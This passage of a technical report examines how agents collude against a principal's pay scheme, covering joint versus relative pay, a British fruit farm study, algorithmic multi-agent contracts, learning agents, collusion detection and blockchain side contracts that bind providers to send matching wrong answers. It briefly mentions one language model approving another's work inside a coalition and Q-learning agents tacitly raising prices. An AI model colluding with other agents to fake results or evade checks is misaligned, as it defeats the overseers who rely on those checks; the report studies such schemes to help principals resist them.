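It falls as the agents become more patient, because they care more about the punishment. Comparing the expected wage bills, joint pay is at least as cheap as relative pay if

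*γ ≤ p(1 − p) × δq/(1 + δq)*

When both agents work, each result has variance p(1 − p), so the correlation between the two results must be at most δq/(1 + δq), which is always below 1/2.

The table shows the average pay per agent needed to get both agents to work in the earlier case, where working costs an agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Correlation of results | Relative pay | Joint pay, one round | Joint pay, repeated, δ = 0.9 |
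|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.13 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.55 |

With these numbers, relative pay and repeated joint pay cost the same at a correlation of about 0.26.

The comparison favors relative pay because it assumes that the agents don't collude under it. At a correlation of 0.25, the relative bonus is 12.5. Each agent nets 0.5 if both work and 2.5 if both shirk, while one who works alone nets 4.5. Joint shirking therefore holds if the discount factor δ is at least (4.5 − 2.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. A principal whose agents have a discount factor of 0.9 can't count on both working for 1.50 each.

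Joint pay also has a weakness, because agents who are both shirking have little reason to start working. With a correlation of 0 and a bonus of 2.16, each agent nets 0.38 if both work and 0.34 if both shirk, so they prefer the principal's plan only slightly. An agent who starts working while the other shirks loses 0.31.

### Taking turns at work

Joint pay is also vulnerable to turn-taking when one worker is almost as good as two. Suppose the two managers in Glover's example with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 now work together indefinitely. With a bonus of 2, each nets 0.6 if both always work. If they take turns, the one who works nets 0.4 and the other 1.4, an average of 0.9. The principal must raise the bonus to 5 to stop very patient managers from taking turns. That is half of what separate incentives would cost, but more than twice the bonus that makes working as good for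 the pair as shirking.

Glover compares this to students who take turns doing the group assignment, and suggests that a teacher could also require a group presentation so that everyone's effort matters.

The team project is closer to that presentation, because one worker alone achieves little: it succeeds with probability 0.9 if both agents work, 0.3 if one does and 0 if neither does. If both agents shirk after a betrayal, the bonus each needs is 0.12/(0.6 + 0.3δ). This falls from 0.2 for agents who never meet again to 0.138 when δ is 0.9, so the principal keeps 0.65 on average instead of 0.54. Agents with an enforceable side contract need a similar bonus, 0.133.

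The agents can still take turns if either can do both jobs, at a total cost of 0.14 and with a 0.7 chance of success. The one who works loses 0.043 in that round and the other gains 0.097. Over time each averages 0.027 a round, compared with 0.004 if both work as planned. When δ is 0.9, an agent does better by taking its turn than by ending the arrangement. Having one agent do both jobs required a side payment in a single round, but repetition removes that need. The principal's expected share falls to 0.51.

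Relative pay creates the same temptation, since each agent is most likely to earn a bonus when the other shirks. Glover concludes that paying each agent only for its own performance can sometimes be best. The agents then gain nothing by colluding, though they also have no reason to police each other.

### Fruit pickers on a British farm

A fruit farm in the UK switched from relative to individual pay midway through its 2002 season. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, followed 142 pickers over 108 days, with half of those days under each scheme.

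At first, the farm set the rate per kilogram so that the average picker in a field earned a fixed hourly wage. If everyone picked half as much, the rate doubled and nobody's pay changed. In a field of 40 pickers, one who picked 10% more would earn about 9.7% more, and the other 39 would together lose the same amount. The managers had chosen this scheme to keep weather and field conditions from affecting pay, which is the usual argument for relative pay. They dropped it because they thought the pickers were too slow.

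Under the new scheme, the farm fixed the rate before picking began and did not revise it. The average picker's productivity rose by at least 50%, with no loss of quality. The farm gave no warning of the change, and the tasks, technology and managers stayed the same. Still, this is a before-and-after comparison on one farm, with no group that stayed on relative pay.

The size of the increase suggests that the pickers had been working less for each other's sake. In a large field, a selfish picker has almost as much reason to work under relative pay as under piece rates, because one person's output barely changes the average. Pickers who cared only about the group's total payoff would have worked even less than these pickers did. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the average picker weighted their own benefit about twice as heavily as the benefits to everyone else.

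Under relative pay, a picker worked more slowly when friends made up a larger share of the group, especially in small groups, but the presence of friends made no difference under piece rates. This is stronger evidence than the overall increase because it compares the same person on days with different co-workers.

The pickers might have held back out of kindness or because they feared retaliation. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005) separates the two explanations using a second crop, where pickers could not see one another and did not hold back for each other's sake. Someone who slows down purely out of concern for friends would do so even when unobserved, so the result rules out pure altruism and fits tacit collusion. The result doesn't show how the pickers punished anyone who worked too fast. They all lived on the farm, so the punishment could have happened outside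 the fields.

In a later study, *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) find that friends affect productivity even when one worker's effort has no effect on another's pay. Workers speed up alongside friends who are more able than they are and slow down alongside friends who are less able. The two effects could cancel out on average, which might explain why friends seemed to have no effect under piece rates in the earlier study. The finding also means that a slowdown among friends is not always collusion.

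### Evidence from other groups

Some groups have used the same kind of pressure to work harder. According to Fleckinger and colleagues, Knez and Simester (2001) attributed an improvement in employee performance at Continental Airlines to a new collective bonus, which led employees to monitor each other within their work groups. Li (2012) compared several models of top executives' pay by checking whether each implied consistent attitudes to risk. Glover reports that a model similar to that of Arya and colleagues did best, ahead of both a model of individual incentives and one with enforceable side contracts.

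Laboratory results are also mixed, as in the tournament experiments by Hannan, Towry and Zhang. In games where players can contribute to a common good, they generally contribute about halfway between the selfish amount and the amount that is best for the group, which resembles the partial restraint of the fruit pickers. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) found that competitors sometimes sabotage each other, which is the opposite of collusion.

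Human studies can therefore establish that groups do collude without enforceable contracts, and that seeing each other's work helps them do it. They can't give a general rate of collusion, because a figure like the 50% on the farm reflects who the pickers were, how large the fields were and the fact that they lived together. The thresholds for δ apply more widely, because they depend only on payoffs, patience and the chance of detection. But they show only which arrangements can last, not which one agents will adopt, and the same pair can often sustain hard work, joint shirking or taking turns under a single contract.

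## Contracts computed by algorithm for many agents, 2006 to 2026

The contracts discussed so far mostly involve two or three agents whom the principal has already picked. A platform with hundreds of possible workers also has to decide whom to pay. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan took up this problem in 2006, and computer scientists have since written algorithms that choose the agents and set their shares. Under these contracts, no agent gains by deviating alone and no group gains by quitting together, but a group can still gain by passing the work to someone cheaper or by faking success.

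### Choosing whom to pay

The team project is a small case of the model that Dütting and colleagues use in *Multi-Agent Contracts*. If the agents in a set S work, the project succeeds with probability f(S), which is also the expected reward, since success is worth 1 to the principal. The smallest share that keeps agent i working is again the agent's cost, cᵢ, divided by the agent's marginal contribution:

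*αᵢ = cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S without i))*

Agents outside S get nothing. The principal expects to keep

*g(S) = (1 − sum of the shares) × f(S)*

The best set of agents to hire is hard to find because each agent's share applies to the value of the whole project, not just the part that agent adds. Suppose success is worth 1, agent A adds 0.6 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.06, and agent B adds 0.1 at a cost of 0.015. A needs a share of 0.1, so hiring A alone leaves the principal 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. B needs a share of 0.15, so hiring both leaves 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. The principal therefore hires only A, although B's work is worth far more than it costs. If B's cost were 0.01, B would need a share of only 0.1, and hiring both would leave 0.56.

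With 30 agents there are more than a billion possible sets. Even when each agent adds a fixed amount, as here, no known algorithm finds the best set quickly in every case, although a fast algorithm can get as close to the best result as the principal likes. The problem is harder when the reward is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less when more of the others are working. Dütting and colleagues give each agent a price that rises with the square root of the agent's cost, and look for the set whose chance of success exceeds its total price by the most. They then remove agents until those left contribute enough to need only small shares of the reward.

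This gives the principal at least a constant fraction of the best possible payoff, though a simplified version of the proof guarantees only 1/128 of it. If each agent adds more when others work, as in the team project, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction, under a standard assumption about computation.

This work still tests contracts only against deviations by single agents. Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction to the field does not discuss coalitions or side payments. In *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), Feldman describes the danger in teams as free riding on others' effort.

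*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) surveys two decades of contract theory. Its account of contracts with many agents covers computation and ruling out unwanted equilibria. It also reports results on coalitions, but for a different problem, in which agents request shares of a limited resource. Goubko showed in 2003 that under certain allocation rules no coalition can improve on a Nash equilibrium if its members can trade neither the resource nor money.

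### Why a group gains nothing by quitting

The argument showing that the team project was safe from joint shirking also applies to every contract that uses the shares above, provided that f never falls when an agent joins. This general result was calculated for this report and is not a published theorem.

If a group T within S stops working, the chance of success falls by at least as much as if any one member i had quit alone:

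*f(S) − f(S without T) ≥ f(S) − f(S without i)*

If both sides are multiplied by agent i's share, the left side is the expected pay that i loses by quitting and the right side is cᵢ, the effort that i saves. None of the agents who quit gains, so the group has no surplus to fund side payments. Adding agents who keep working doesn't help, because they save no effort and their own shares lose value.

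If A and B both have jobs in the example above, with shares of 0.1 each, quitting together saves them 0.07 in effort. It costs them 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 in expected pay, because when either one quits, the other's expected pay falls too.

The argument still works if the principal pays more than the smallest shares. It also covers agents who each have several tasks and drop some of them, as long as no agent would gain by dropping tasks unilaterally. But it requires the condition on f, which fails in Barlo and Özdoğan's example of two agents who gain by reducing their effort together.

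### Passing the work to a cheaper agent

The proof covers hired agents who stop working, but not the possibility that an agent the principal did not hire starts working. Suppose agent 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 at a cost of 0.2, and agent 2 succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.05. If both work independently, the project succeeds with probability 0.92. The principal does best by hiring agent 1 alone for a share of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 for the principal. Hiring agent 2 alone would leave 0.55, and hiring both would require shares totaling more than 1.

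Agent 1's share just covers the cost of effort, so the two agents together net nothing. If agent 1 instead pays agent 2 to do the work, agent 1's share is worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and agent 2's effort costs 0.05. The pair now nets 0.10, and a payment of 0.10 to agent 2 leaves each agent with 0.05. The principal's payoff falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

| Who works | Chance of success | Agents' total | Principal |
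|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, as planned | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Agent 2, paid by agent 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.69 |

When the principal hires one agent for the smallest share, it keeps f − c, so it wants the agent with the largest f − c. The agents gain from a swap whenever the replacement has a lower cost per unit of success, c/f. This ratio is 0.08 for agent 2 and 0.25 for agent 1. The contract is therefore vulnerable whenever the agent with the largest f − c doesn't also have the lowest c/f, which must be common among workers of different quality.

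Raising agent 1's share doesn't solve the problem. The pair prefers agent 1 working alone to agent 2 working alone only if the share is at least 0.75, but from about 0.42 it prefers both working to agent 1 working alone. A principal who expects a swap does better to hire agent 2 directly for a share of 0.083 and keep 0.55, which reduces the loss from 0.15 to 0.05.

### Faking a shared result

In this model, the agents' pay depends on f(S), which is also what the principal receives. The model therefore cannot represent a success signal that the agents can produce without doing the work.

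In the team project, the two agents prefer faking to honest work if faking costs them less than 0.24 + 0.1B in total, where B is the sum of their shares. Suppose that together they can force the signal at a cost of 0.05 each, but neither can do so alone. They then prefer faking to honest work whatever B is. If B is below 0.1, they won't fake, but they won't work either, so no linear contract based on this signal gets honest work from the pair.

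In general, a team that expects to succeed honestly with probability f(S) will prefer honest work to a certain fake only if

*cost of faking ≥ cost of working + B × (1 − f(S))*

The last term appears because honest agents sometimes fail and go unpaid. It grows with B, so larger shares make the condition harder to meet.

Checks reverse this effect. If the principal catches a fake with probability d and then pays nothing, faking yields (1 − d)B − 0.10. Honest work is better if d is at least 0.45 when the total share is 0.4, but one third is enough when the share is 0.6, because the agents have more to lose. This assumes the checker isn't part of the coalition, which may be false when, for example, one language model approves another's work.

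### Pay that rises together

If the agents can't fake the result, linear shares limit the damage they can do, even through deals the principal has never thought of. In the team project, the agents together hold 40% of the reward and net 0.12 by working. They will jointly switch to something else only if it also nets them at least 0.12. Since the cost of effort can't be negative, their 40% must then be worth at least 0.12, so the chance of success must be at least 0.3. That makes the principal's 60% worth at least 0.18.

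This slightly extends a result that Carroll proved in 2015 for a single agent, described by Novikov, by replacing the agent with the colluding pair. A total share of about 0.52 gives the best guarantee, but raises it only from 0.18 to 0.21. It also lowers the principal's payoff from 0.54 to 0.44 when the agents work as planned, so it is not worth using unless collusion is likely. In the swap example above, the guarantee is zero because agent 1's share left the agents nothing to lose. The algorithms choose the smallest shares that work, which can leave the principal most exposed to such deals.

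Dai and Toikka (2022) studied a principal that knows some of the agents' options but considers any others possible. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) reports their finding that linear contracts give the principal the best worst-case payoff. A contract that makes the agents compete can leave the principal with nothing, because the agents may be playing a prisoner's dilemma that the principal doesn't know about.

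The following simple example is not Dai and Toikka's own. Two agents each always succeed if they work, which costs them 0.2 each, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. Unknown to the principal, an agent can also steal the other's work at no cost. The thief then succeeds and the victim fails, but if both try to steal, there is nothing to take and both fail. Under competitive pay, an agent gets 1 for succeeding alone and 0.5 if both succeed. Under shared pay, each agent gets 0.25 for every success, whoever achieves it. The table shows pay minus cost.

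| Actions | Competitive pay (agent 1, agent 2) | Shared pay (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Agent 1 steals from agent 2 | 1.00, −0.20 | 0.25, 0.05 |
| Both steal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both contracts cost the principal the same if the agents work. Working is the dominant strategy under shared pay, but stealing is dominant under competitive pay, so nothing gets done.

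Shared pay is also less vulnerable to a side contract. With competitive pay, the agents collect 1 in total whether one or both succeed, so having only one of them work raises their combined payoff from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the principal with nothing. With shared pay, the same arrangement gives them only 0.3.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who knows the average result of each action but not how much the results vary. In team production, contracts that are not a linear payment plus a constant then lead to zero effort in the worst case. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends Dai and Toikka's model to principals who draw the agents' shares at random.

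These results depend on how much uncertainty the principal guards against. Kambhampati studies a principal who knows that the agents are identical and can't affect each other's results. Pay should still depend on the other agent's success, but no longer linearly. In one example, an agent who works is certain to succeed at a cost of 0.25, but the agents may also have a cheaper action unknown to the principal. A bonus of 0.5 for each agent's own success guarantees the principal 0.25 per agent. Paying each agent that bonus only if both succeed guarantees 0.375, because the principal pays less when both take the cheaper action. With more unknown actions, the agents can undercut each other step by step, which lowers the guarantee, but for two agents who each succeed or fail, the best contract still rewards joint success.

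In the worst case for this joint bonus, the cheaper action is free and succeeds slightly more than half the time. Each agent prefers that action whatever the other does, so both take it and each nets about 0.125. If they could enforce an agreement to work, each would net 0.25 and the principal would keep 0.5 per agent, so the agreement would help everyone, as in Itoh's models.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

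Software agents may repeat a task many times and gradually favour the actions that have given high payoffs, rather than work out an equilibrium before they act. An agent's regret is the amount by which its total payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned, given what the others did in each round. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

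The long-run play of such learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A distribution over joint actions is in this set if no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution:

*average payoff from the fixed action − average payoff from the distribution ≤ 0*

In the tournament with a prize of 6, suppose both agents work in half the rounds and both shirk in the other half. Each averages 4. If one agent always worked while the other kept to the pattern, it would average 2, and if it always shirked, it would average 3. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the agents never settle on one action.

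Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train a neural network to design contracts for agents that behave in this way. The network proposes payments, a second network that is already trained predicts the resulting equilibrium, and the first then adjusts the payments to improve the predicted result. A single trained network can handle games with two to sixteen actions per agent. When several equilibria are possible, the method always predicts the most random one, so the principal may get a different result if the agents settle on another.

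*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this uncertainty for submodular rewards. Its robustness theorem shows that an efficient algorithm can convert any contract, together with any pure Nash equilibrium of it (one in which agents don't randomize), into a new contract. Whichever coarse correlated equilibrium the learners reach under the new contract, the principal gets at least a constant fraction of the original payoff.

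If agents can only work or shirk, it is enough to pay each agent in S slightly more than the smallest share that covers its cost of effort when everyone else in S is working. With submodular rewards, an agent contributes least in that case, so the payment more than covers its cost in every other case too. Working is therefore a dominant strategy, and no-regret learners can't settle on anything else. The theorem also covers agents with many possible actions, for whom this method doesn't work.

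Dütting and colleagues also prove a lifting theorem, which bounds how much a principal could gain by steering agents towards a random mixture of actions. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan showed in 2010 that such mixtures sometimes earn the principal more than any pure equilibrium, and conjectured that the gain is at most a constant factor when rewards are submodular. The theorem confirms the conjecture and extends it to coarse correlated equilibria and a broader class of rewards. For general rewards, the gain can be arbitrarily large even with only four agents.

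The team project is not submodular, because the first agent to work adds 0.3 to the chance of success and the second adds 0.6. With shares of 0.2, it is also an equilibrium for both agents to shirk, and learners may get stuck in it. The unequal shares of 0.4 and 0.2 remove that equilibrium. Novikov credits the general version of this scheme to Winter, who showed that a principal may have to pay identical agents different amounts. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport later found that the principal can save money by keeping agents unsure of their place in the order. That would be difficult if the agents could show each other their contracts.

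### Why learners are not colluders

A contract that works for every group of no-regret learners can still fail against a coalition. With a prize of 11, working is a dominant strategy in the tournament, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both agents to work, and no-regret learners will do so, as the principal wants. But two agents with an enforceable agreement will both shirk, because each then gets 6 instead of 2.

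The two predictions don't conflict, because colluding agents have high regret. If they both shirk for 1,000 rounds, each earns 6,000. An agent who had worked every round while the other still shirked would have earned 7,000, so each has a regret of 1,000. Two learners who keep their regret close to zero earn only about 2,000 each. The regret calculation holds the partner's behaviour fixed, even though a betrayed partner would soon stop shirking. Assuming that agents have no regret therefore rules out this kind of collusion.

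Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the agents learn and what they are trying to maximize. For instance, agents trained on their combined reward have no reason to keep individual regret low. Novikov notes that Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each action in each situation from experience, have learned to charge prices above the competitive level when competing with each other. They did so without communicating, so he argues that the usual definitions of resistance to coalitions don't capture this behaviour.

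Robustness, as Dütting and colleagues define it, concerns one agent at a time. Their proof of the lifting theorem starts from dropout-stability, which requires each agent to prefer following the plan to doing nothing while the others continue. For shares in a common project, the result on joint quitting above also gives groups some protection, but substitution remains possible. The swap example has submodular rewards, so giving agent 1 a slightly larger share would make the contract safe for learners, but the pair would still gain from the swap.

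### Payments that steer learners

A principal can also keep the original contract and pay learners extra until they reach a better equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches a repeated game and adds payments after each round. The mediator gives a player a small reward for the target action and compensates the player if others deviate from the target, which makes the target action dominant.

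In the tournament with a prize of 6, when one agent shirks, the other gets 2 for working and 6 for shirking too. If the mediator promises slightly more than 4 extra to an agent who works while the other shirks, working becomes dominant. Once both agents have learned to work, the mediator no longer has to pay anyone. Raising the prize to 11 has the same effect, since it adds 5 to an agent's payoff in exactly the case where that agent works and the other shirks.

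Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed total budget is enough if the game lasts long enough, because ignoring a fixed sum would add almost nothing to a learner's average regret. But the average payment per round can shrink to zero as the game gets longer. In games where all players choose once per round, at the same time, the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

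In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the moves the players make, not what they would have done otherwise. A fixed limit on the payment in any one round then makes steering impossible in some games. Steering becomes possible if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment then falls only in proportion to T^(−1/8). All these results assume the mediator sees the players' moves, but a principal facing hidden actions does not see them.

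Agents can collude to keep collecting steering payments. With the extra 5, two agents who take turns working and shirking get 7 in total per round, compared with 4 if both work. The mediator would have to pay in every round, so its average payment would never shrink. As with the prize of 11, the agents would get even more if both shirked.

### Contracts for reinforcement learners

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study tasks in which one action affects what the agent can do next. The principal sees the current situation and offers payments for the possible outcomes. The agent then chooses an action that the principal cannot see. The outcome determines both the payment and the next situation.

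In a small example, the agent can take an action that costs it 0.8 and produces the good outcome with probability 0.9, or do nothing and get that outcome with probability 0.1. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays 1 for the good outcome, the costly action raises the agent's expected pay by 0.8, which is just enough to make the agent choose it. The principal then keeps an average of 0.5 per step, compared with 0.16 if it offers nothing.

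For longer tasks, the algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the best contracts given that response. If the task has T steps, the algorithm takes at most T + 1 rounds to reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side would want to change its plan at any point. Ivanov and colleagues then replace the exact calculations with neural networks. Errors in the networks might lead an agent to narrowly prefer the wrong action, so the principal can add a small extra payment, called a nudge, to prevent this.

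One experiment uses the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour, so the agents' total reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal wants to maximize this total while paying as little as possible. The learned contracts come close to equilibrium when tested against newly trained agents, and they achieve much higher total rewards than a simpler hand-written payment rule with the same spending.

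The Coin Game is an easy case with respect to collusion because, payments aside, the agents' combined interest matches the principal's goal. Two agents who could enforce an agreement would leave each other's coins alone without being paid to. But they might try to bring about the situations in which the principal pays most. The tests don't measure this risk because they train each agent to maximize its own reward.

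### Looking for collusion in the results

A principal who can't design collusion away can try to detect it. In *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection*, the principal pays agent i

*wᵢ = Xᵢ × (λ − X₁ − X₂)*

where X₁ and X₂ are the two agents' outputs and λ is a number the principal chooses. Each agent's output lowers the rate at which the principal pays both of them, as in a market where extra supply lowers the price. Effort a costs an agent a²/(2θ), so a higher type θ means cheaper effort.

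The agents can collude by producing less. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* considers two agents of the same type who each supply half the effort that a single agent would choose alone. They gain from this if θ is above (1 + √17)/8, or about 0.64.

Agents below this threshold may still collude, because the threshold applies only to that particular deal. Agents of any type can gain from a smaller cut in effort. When each agent has chosen its best effort, a slight reduction barely lowers its own payoff but raises the other agent's rate. The table gives the results for λ = 1, before a deduction for noise that is the same in every row.

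| Arrangement | θ = 0.5: effort, payoff per agent | θ = 1: effort, payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts alone | 0.200, 0.0800 | 0.250, 0.0938 |
| Each supplies half a lone agent's effort | 0.125, 0.0781 | 0.167, 0.0972 |
| Best equal cut | 0.167, 0.0833 | 0.200, 0.1000 |

If the principal deals with the agents only a limited number of times, the agents can keep these gains even if the principal knows their types. If the relationship continues indefinitely, the principal can compare each agent's average output over n rounds with the output it would expect from an agent acting alone. If both averages differ from the expected output by more than a set tolerance, the principal changes the payments to penalize both agents from then on. The chance of wrongly flagging an honest agent falls exponentially as n grows.

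The size of the tolerance affects how much agents can gain by colluding undetected. Suppose θ is 1 and random noise moves each output up or down by at most 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.04, a record of about 1,660 rounds guarantees that the principal wrongly flags an honest agent at most 1% of the time. But the agents can each cut their effort from 0.25 to 0.22, which stays within the tolerance and still gives them 84% of the gain from the best equal cut. A longer record doesn't help the principal catch them, because their true average is within the tolerance.

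With a tolerance of 0.01, the agents could keep at most about 36% of the gain, but the principal would need a record of about 26,500 rounds for the same guarantee. Chandrasekher's audits tighten the tolerance as the review phases get longer, but they also need very long records.

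## Side contracts written in code

People who agree to cheat an employer can rarely go to court if one of them breaks the deal, so they have to rely on trust, threats or the prospect of working together again. Software agents can also write the deal as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Many computers keep copies of the blockchain and run the same program, so neither side can stop it or change its terms.

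Each agent pays a deposit into the program, which later reads the result and divides the money by a fixed rule. In the tournament with a prize of 11, the agents could secure joint shirking by agreeing that the winner would pay the loser 3. Without a court, the winner could refuse to pay. If each agent deposits 3 in advance and the program gives both deposits to the loser, the winner can't refuse, so the agents don't have to trust each other or expect to meet again.

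The program can act only on information it receives. It can enforce this deal if the principal publishes the ranking in a form software can read, but it can't enforce a promise about effort unless something records the effort.

### Two cloud providers and three contracts

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies a client that pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares their answers. The client can't do the computation itself, so it will accept a wrong answer if both providers send it. It can ask a trusted third party to check, but that costs more than paying both providers.

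Under the client's contract, each provider receives w for a job that costs c and puts down a deposit d. If the answers differ, the trusted party redoes the computation for a fee F. A provider that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit, which covers the fee, and the rest goes to the other provider if that one was honest. A provider whose partner cheats therefore gets w − c + d − F by being honest and w by sending the same wrong answer. Honesty pays more if

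*d > c + F*

If the partner is honest, a provider that cheats simply loses its deposit. The correct answer is therefore the better choice in both cases.

Suppose w is 5, c is 4, F is 12 and d is 20. Each provider nets 1 if both are honest and 5 if both send the same wrong answer, but one that betrays its partner nets 9. Dong and colleagues call this the Prisoner's contract, because it puts the providers in a prisoner's dilemma.

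The providers can escape the dilemma with a smart contract of their own, the Colluder's contract. The provider that proposes the deal, called the ringleader, offers the other a bribe b, and each puts down a deposit t. A provider that fails to send the agreed wrong answer forfeits its deposit to its partner, and the ringleader would also forfeit the bribe. Dong and colleagues require

*b < c and t > (w − c + d − F) + d − b*

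The first condition leaves the ringleader better off than if it did the work. The second makes the wrong answer the follower's best choice whatever the ringleader does. With a bribe of 2, the deposit must be above 27. The table shows each provider's payoff with a deposit of 30.

| Answers (ringleader, follower) | Client's contract only | With the side contract |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
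| Agreed wrong answer, correct | −20, 9 | 10, −21 |
| Correct, agreed wrong answer | 9, −20 | −23, 12 |
| Both send the agreed wrong answer | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |

Both providers now cheat. A much smaller deposit would also work if each provider expected the other to keep the deal. Apart from the deposit, the ringleader could gain 4 from betrayal and the follower only 2, so a deposit of 5 is enough. The providers get their deposits back, so the side contract costs them little more than the fee for running it, about $0.42 in the 2017 tests.

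The client's reply is the Traitor's contract, which rewards the first provider to report the deal. It works as follows:

1. The ringleader signs the side contract and pays in its deposit and the bribe.
2. The follower reports this to the client before signing, and puts down a deposit of 12 against false reports.
3. The follower then signs the side contract. It sends the agreed wrong answer under the client's original contract and the correct answer under the new one.
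4. The client calls in the trusted party, which finds that both providers sent a wrong answer. Both lose their deposits of 20, and the client pays the follower w + 2d − F = 33.

The follower has complied with the side contract, so it also keeps the bribe. It nets 33 − 20 − 4 + 2 = 11, compared with 7 if it had stayed loyal. The ringleader loses 22. Since either provider would lose by proposing a deal, neither proposes one, and both do the work. If a provider did propose one, the client would still get the correct answer and pay only 5 overall, because the forfeited deposits cover the rest.

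A provider that reports a deal when both have worked honestly loses its deposit of 12 and nets −11.

### Weak points in the offer to traitors

Dong and colleagues argue that the providers can't usefully write another contract to counter the client's offer, because once the trusted party steps in, each provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But the providers could make the side contract destroy both their deposits if the client calls in the trusted party even though the two answers match. A follower who reported the deal would then net 11 − 30 = −19 instead of 7. The ringleader would also lose by reporting, so both would stay silent.

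The program could enforce this clause, because the client's contract records the dispute on the blockchain and the Traitor's contract already reads the outcome from there. The client could offer a larger reward, but the providers could then agree on larger deposits. Dong and colleagues designed their third contract to avoid this kind of escalation. Checking in secret would help the client, for the same reason that Baliga and Sjöström's contract keeps the outsider's message secret.

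The contracts also depend on the two providers having different owners. A single company that controls both accounts nets 10 by sending two matching wrong answers and 2 by working honestly. Betraying itself would cost it 11 overall, so the reward for traitors has no effect.

Random checks work against a common owner as well as against a pair bound by a side contract. If the client checks matching answers with probability p, a provider that cheats expects 5 − 25p. Honest work yields 1, so the client must check at least 16% of jobs. In general, the probability must be at least

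*c/(w + d)*

Checking 16% of jobs costs the client 1.92 per job on average. This raises its total cost to 11.92, hardly less than the 12 it would pay the trusted party to do the whole job. With a deposit of 75, the client would have to check only 5% of jobs, and its total cost would fall to 10.60.

Such deposits burden the providers. Even a deposit of 20 is four times the pay for the job and twenty times the profit. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider with many clients would need a large cash reserve, and they suggest looking into pooled contracts or insurance.

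The trusted party must also be able to tell whether an answer is right, so Dong and colleagues require a computation that always gives the same result. This excludes much of the work people give to language models, such as writing a report, where two honest agents would produce different texts. The trusted party must refuse bribes too, as in Tirole's condition for keeping a supervisor honest. Dong and colleagues also exclude outside payments, such as a bribe from the client's rival.

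### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An outsider can also use a program to promise bribes to agents who have no agreement with each other. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes such a bribe and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The target is a system that asks many people whether a statement is true and pays those who vote with the majority. If everyone expects the others to vote truthfully, each does best by voting truthfully too.

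Suppose the statement is false and each voter in the majority earns 10. The attacker promises 11 to anyone who votes "true", but only if "true" loses.

| Vote | Most others vote "false" | Most others vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 10 | 0 |
| "True", without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
| "True", with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

Voting "true" is now better whatever the others do. If everyone votes "true", it wins and the attacker pays nothing. An ordinary bribe, by contrast, costs money when it succeeds. In the Ethereum Foundation's (2016) example of a prisoner's dilemma, the attacker pays 6 to change the outcome.

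The promise works like the larger prize in the tournament, which the principal never expected to pay. Voters have to believe it, so the attacker needs enough money to pay them if the attack fails. With 100 voters, up to 49 could vote "true" and still lose, so the program would have to hold 539.

Buterin considers several defences, one of which is to let the next round of voting decide who earns the rewards from this one, so that the attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. But an attacker who openly pays to corrupt one distant round can make voters expect that round to go wrong, and therefore the round before it, and so on back to the present.

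A simpler defence is to require deposits from voters and take more from the losing side the closer the vote is. If a narrow loss costs each losing voter 1,000, the attacker must promise each of them more than 1,010 and hold nearly 50,000 in total. A successful attack still costs the attacker nothing, but fewer people can afford to attempt it.

The voters could also exploit the attacker. If 51 vote "false" and 49 vote "true", the system pays the first group and the attacker pays the second, for a total of 1,049 instead of 1,000. Buterin points out that this split is unstable, because each voter would rather vote "true". An enforceable side contract could hold the voters to their assigned votes, and their collusion would then protect the correct result.

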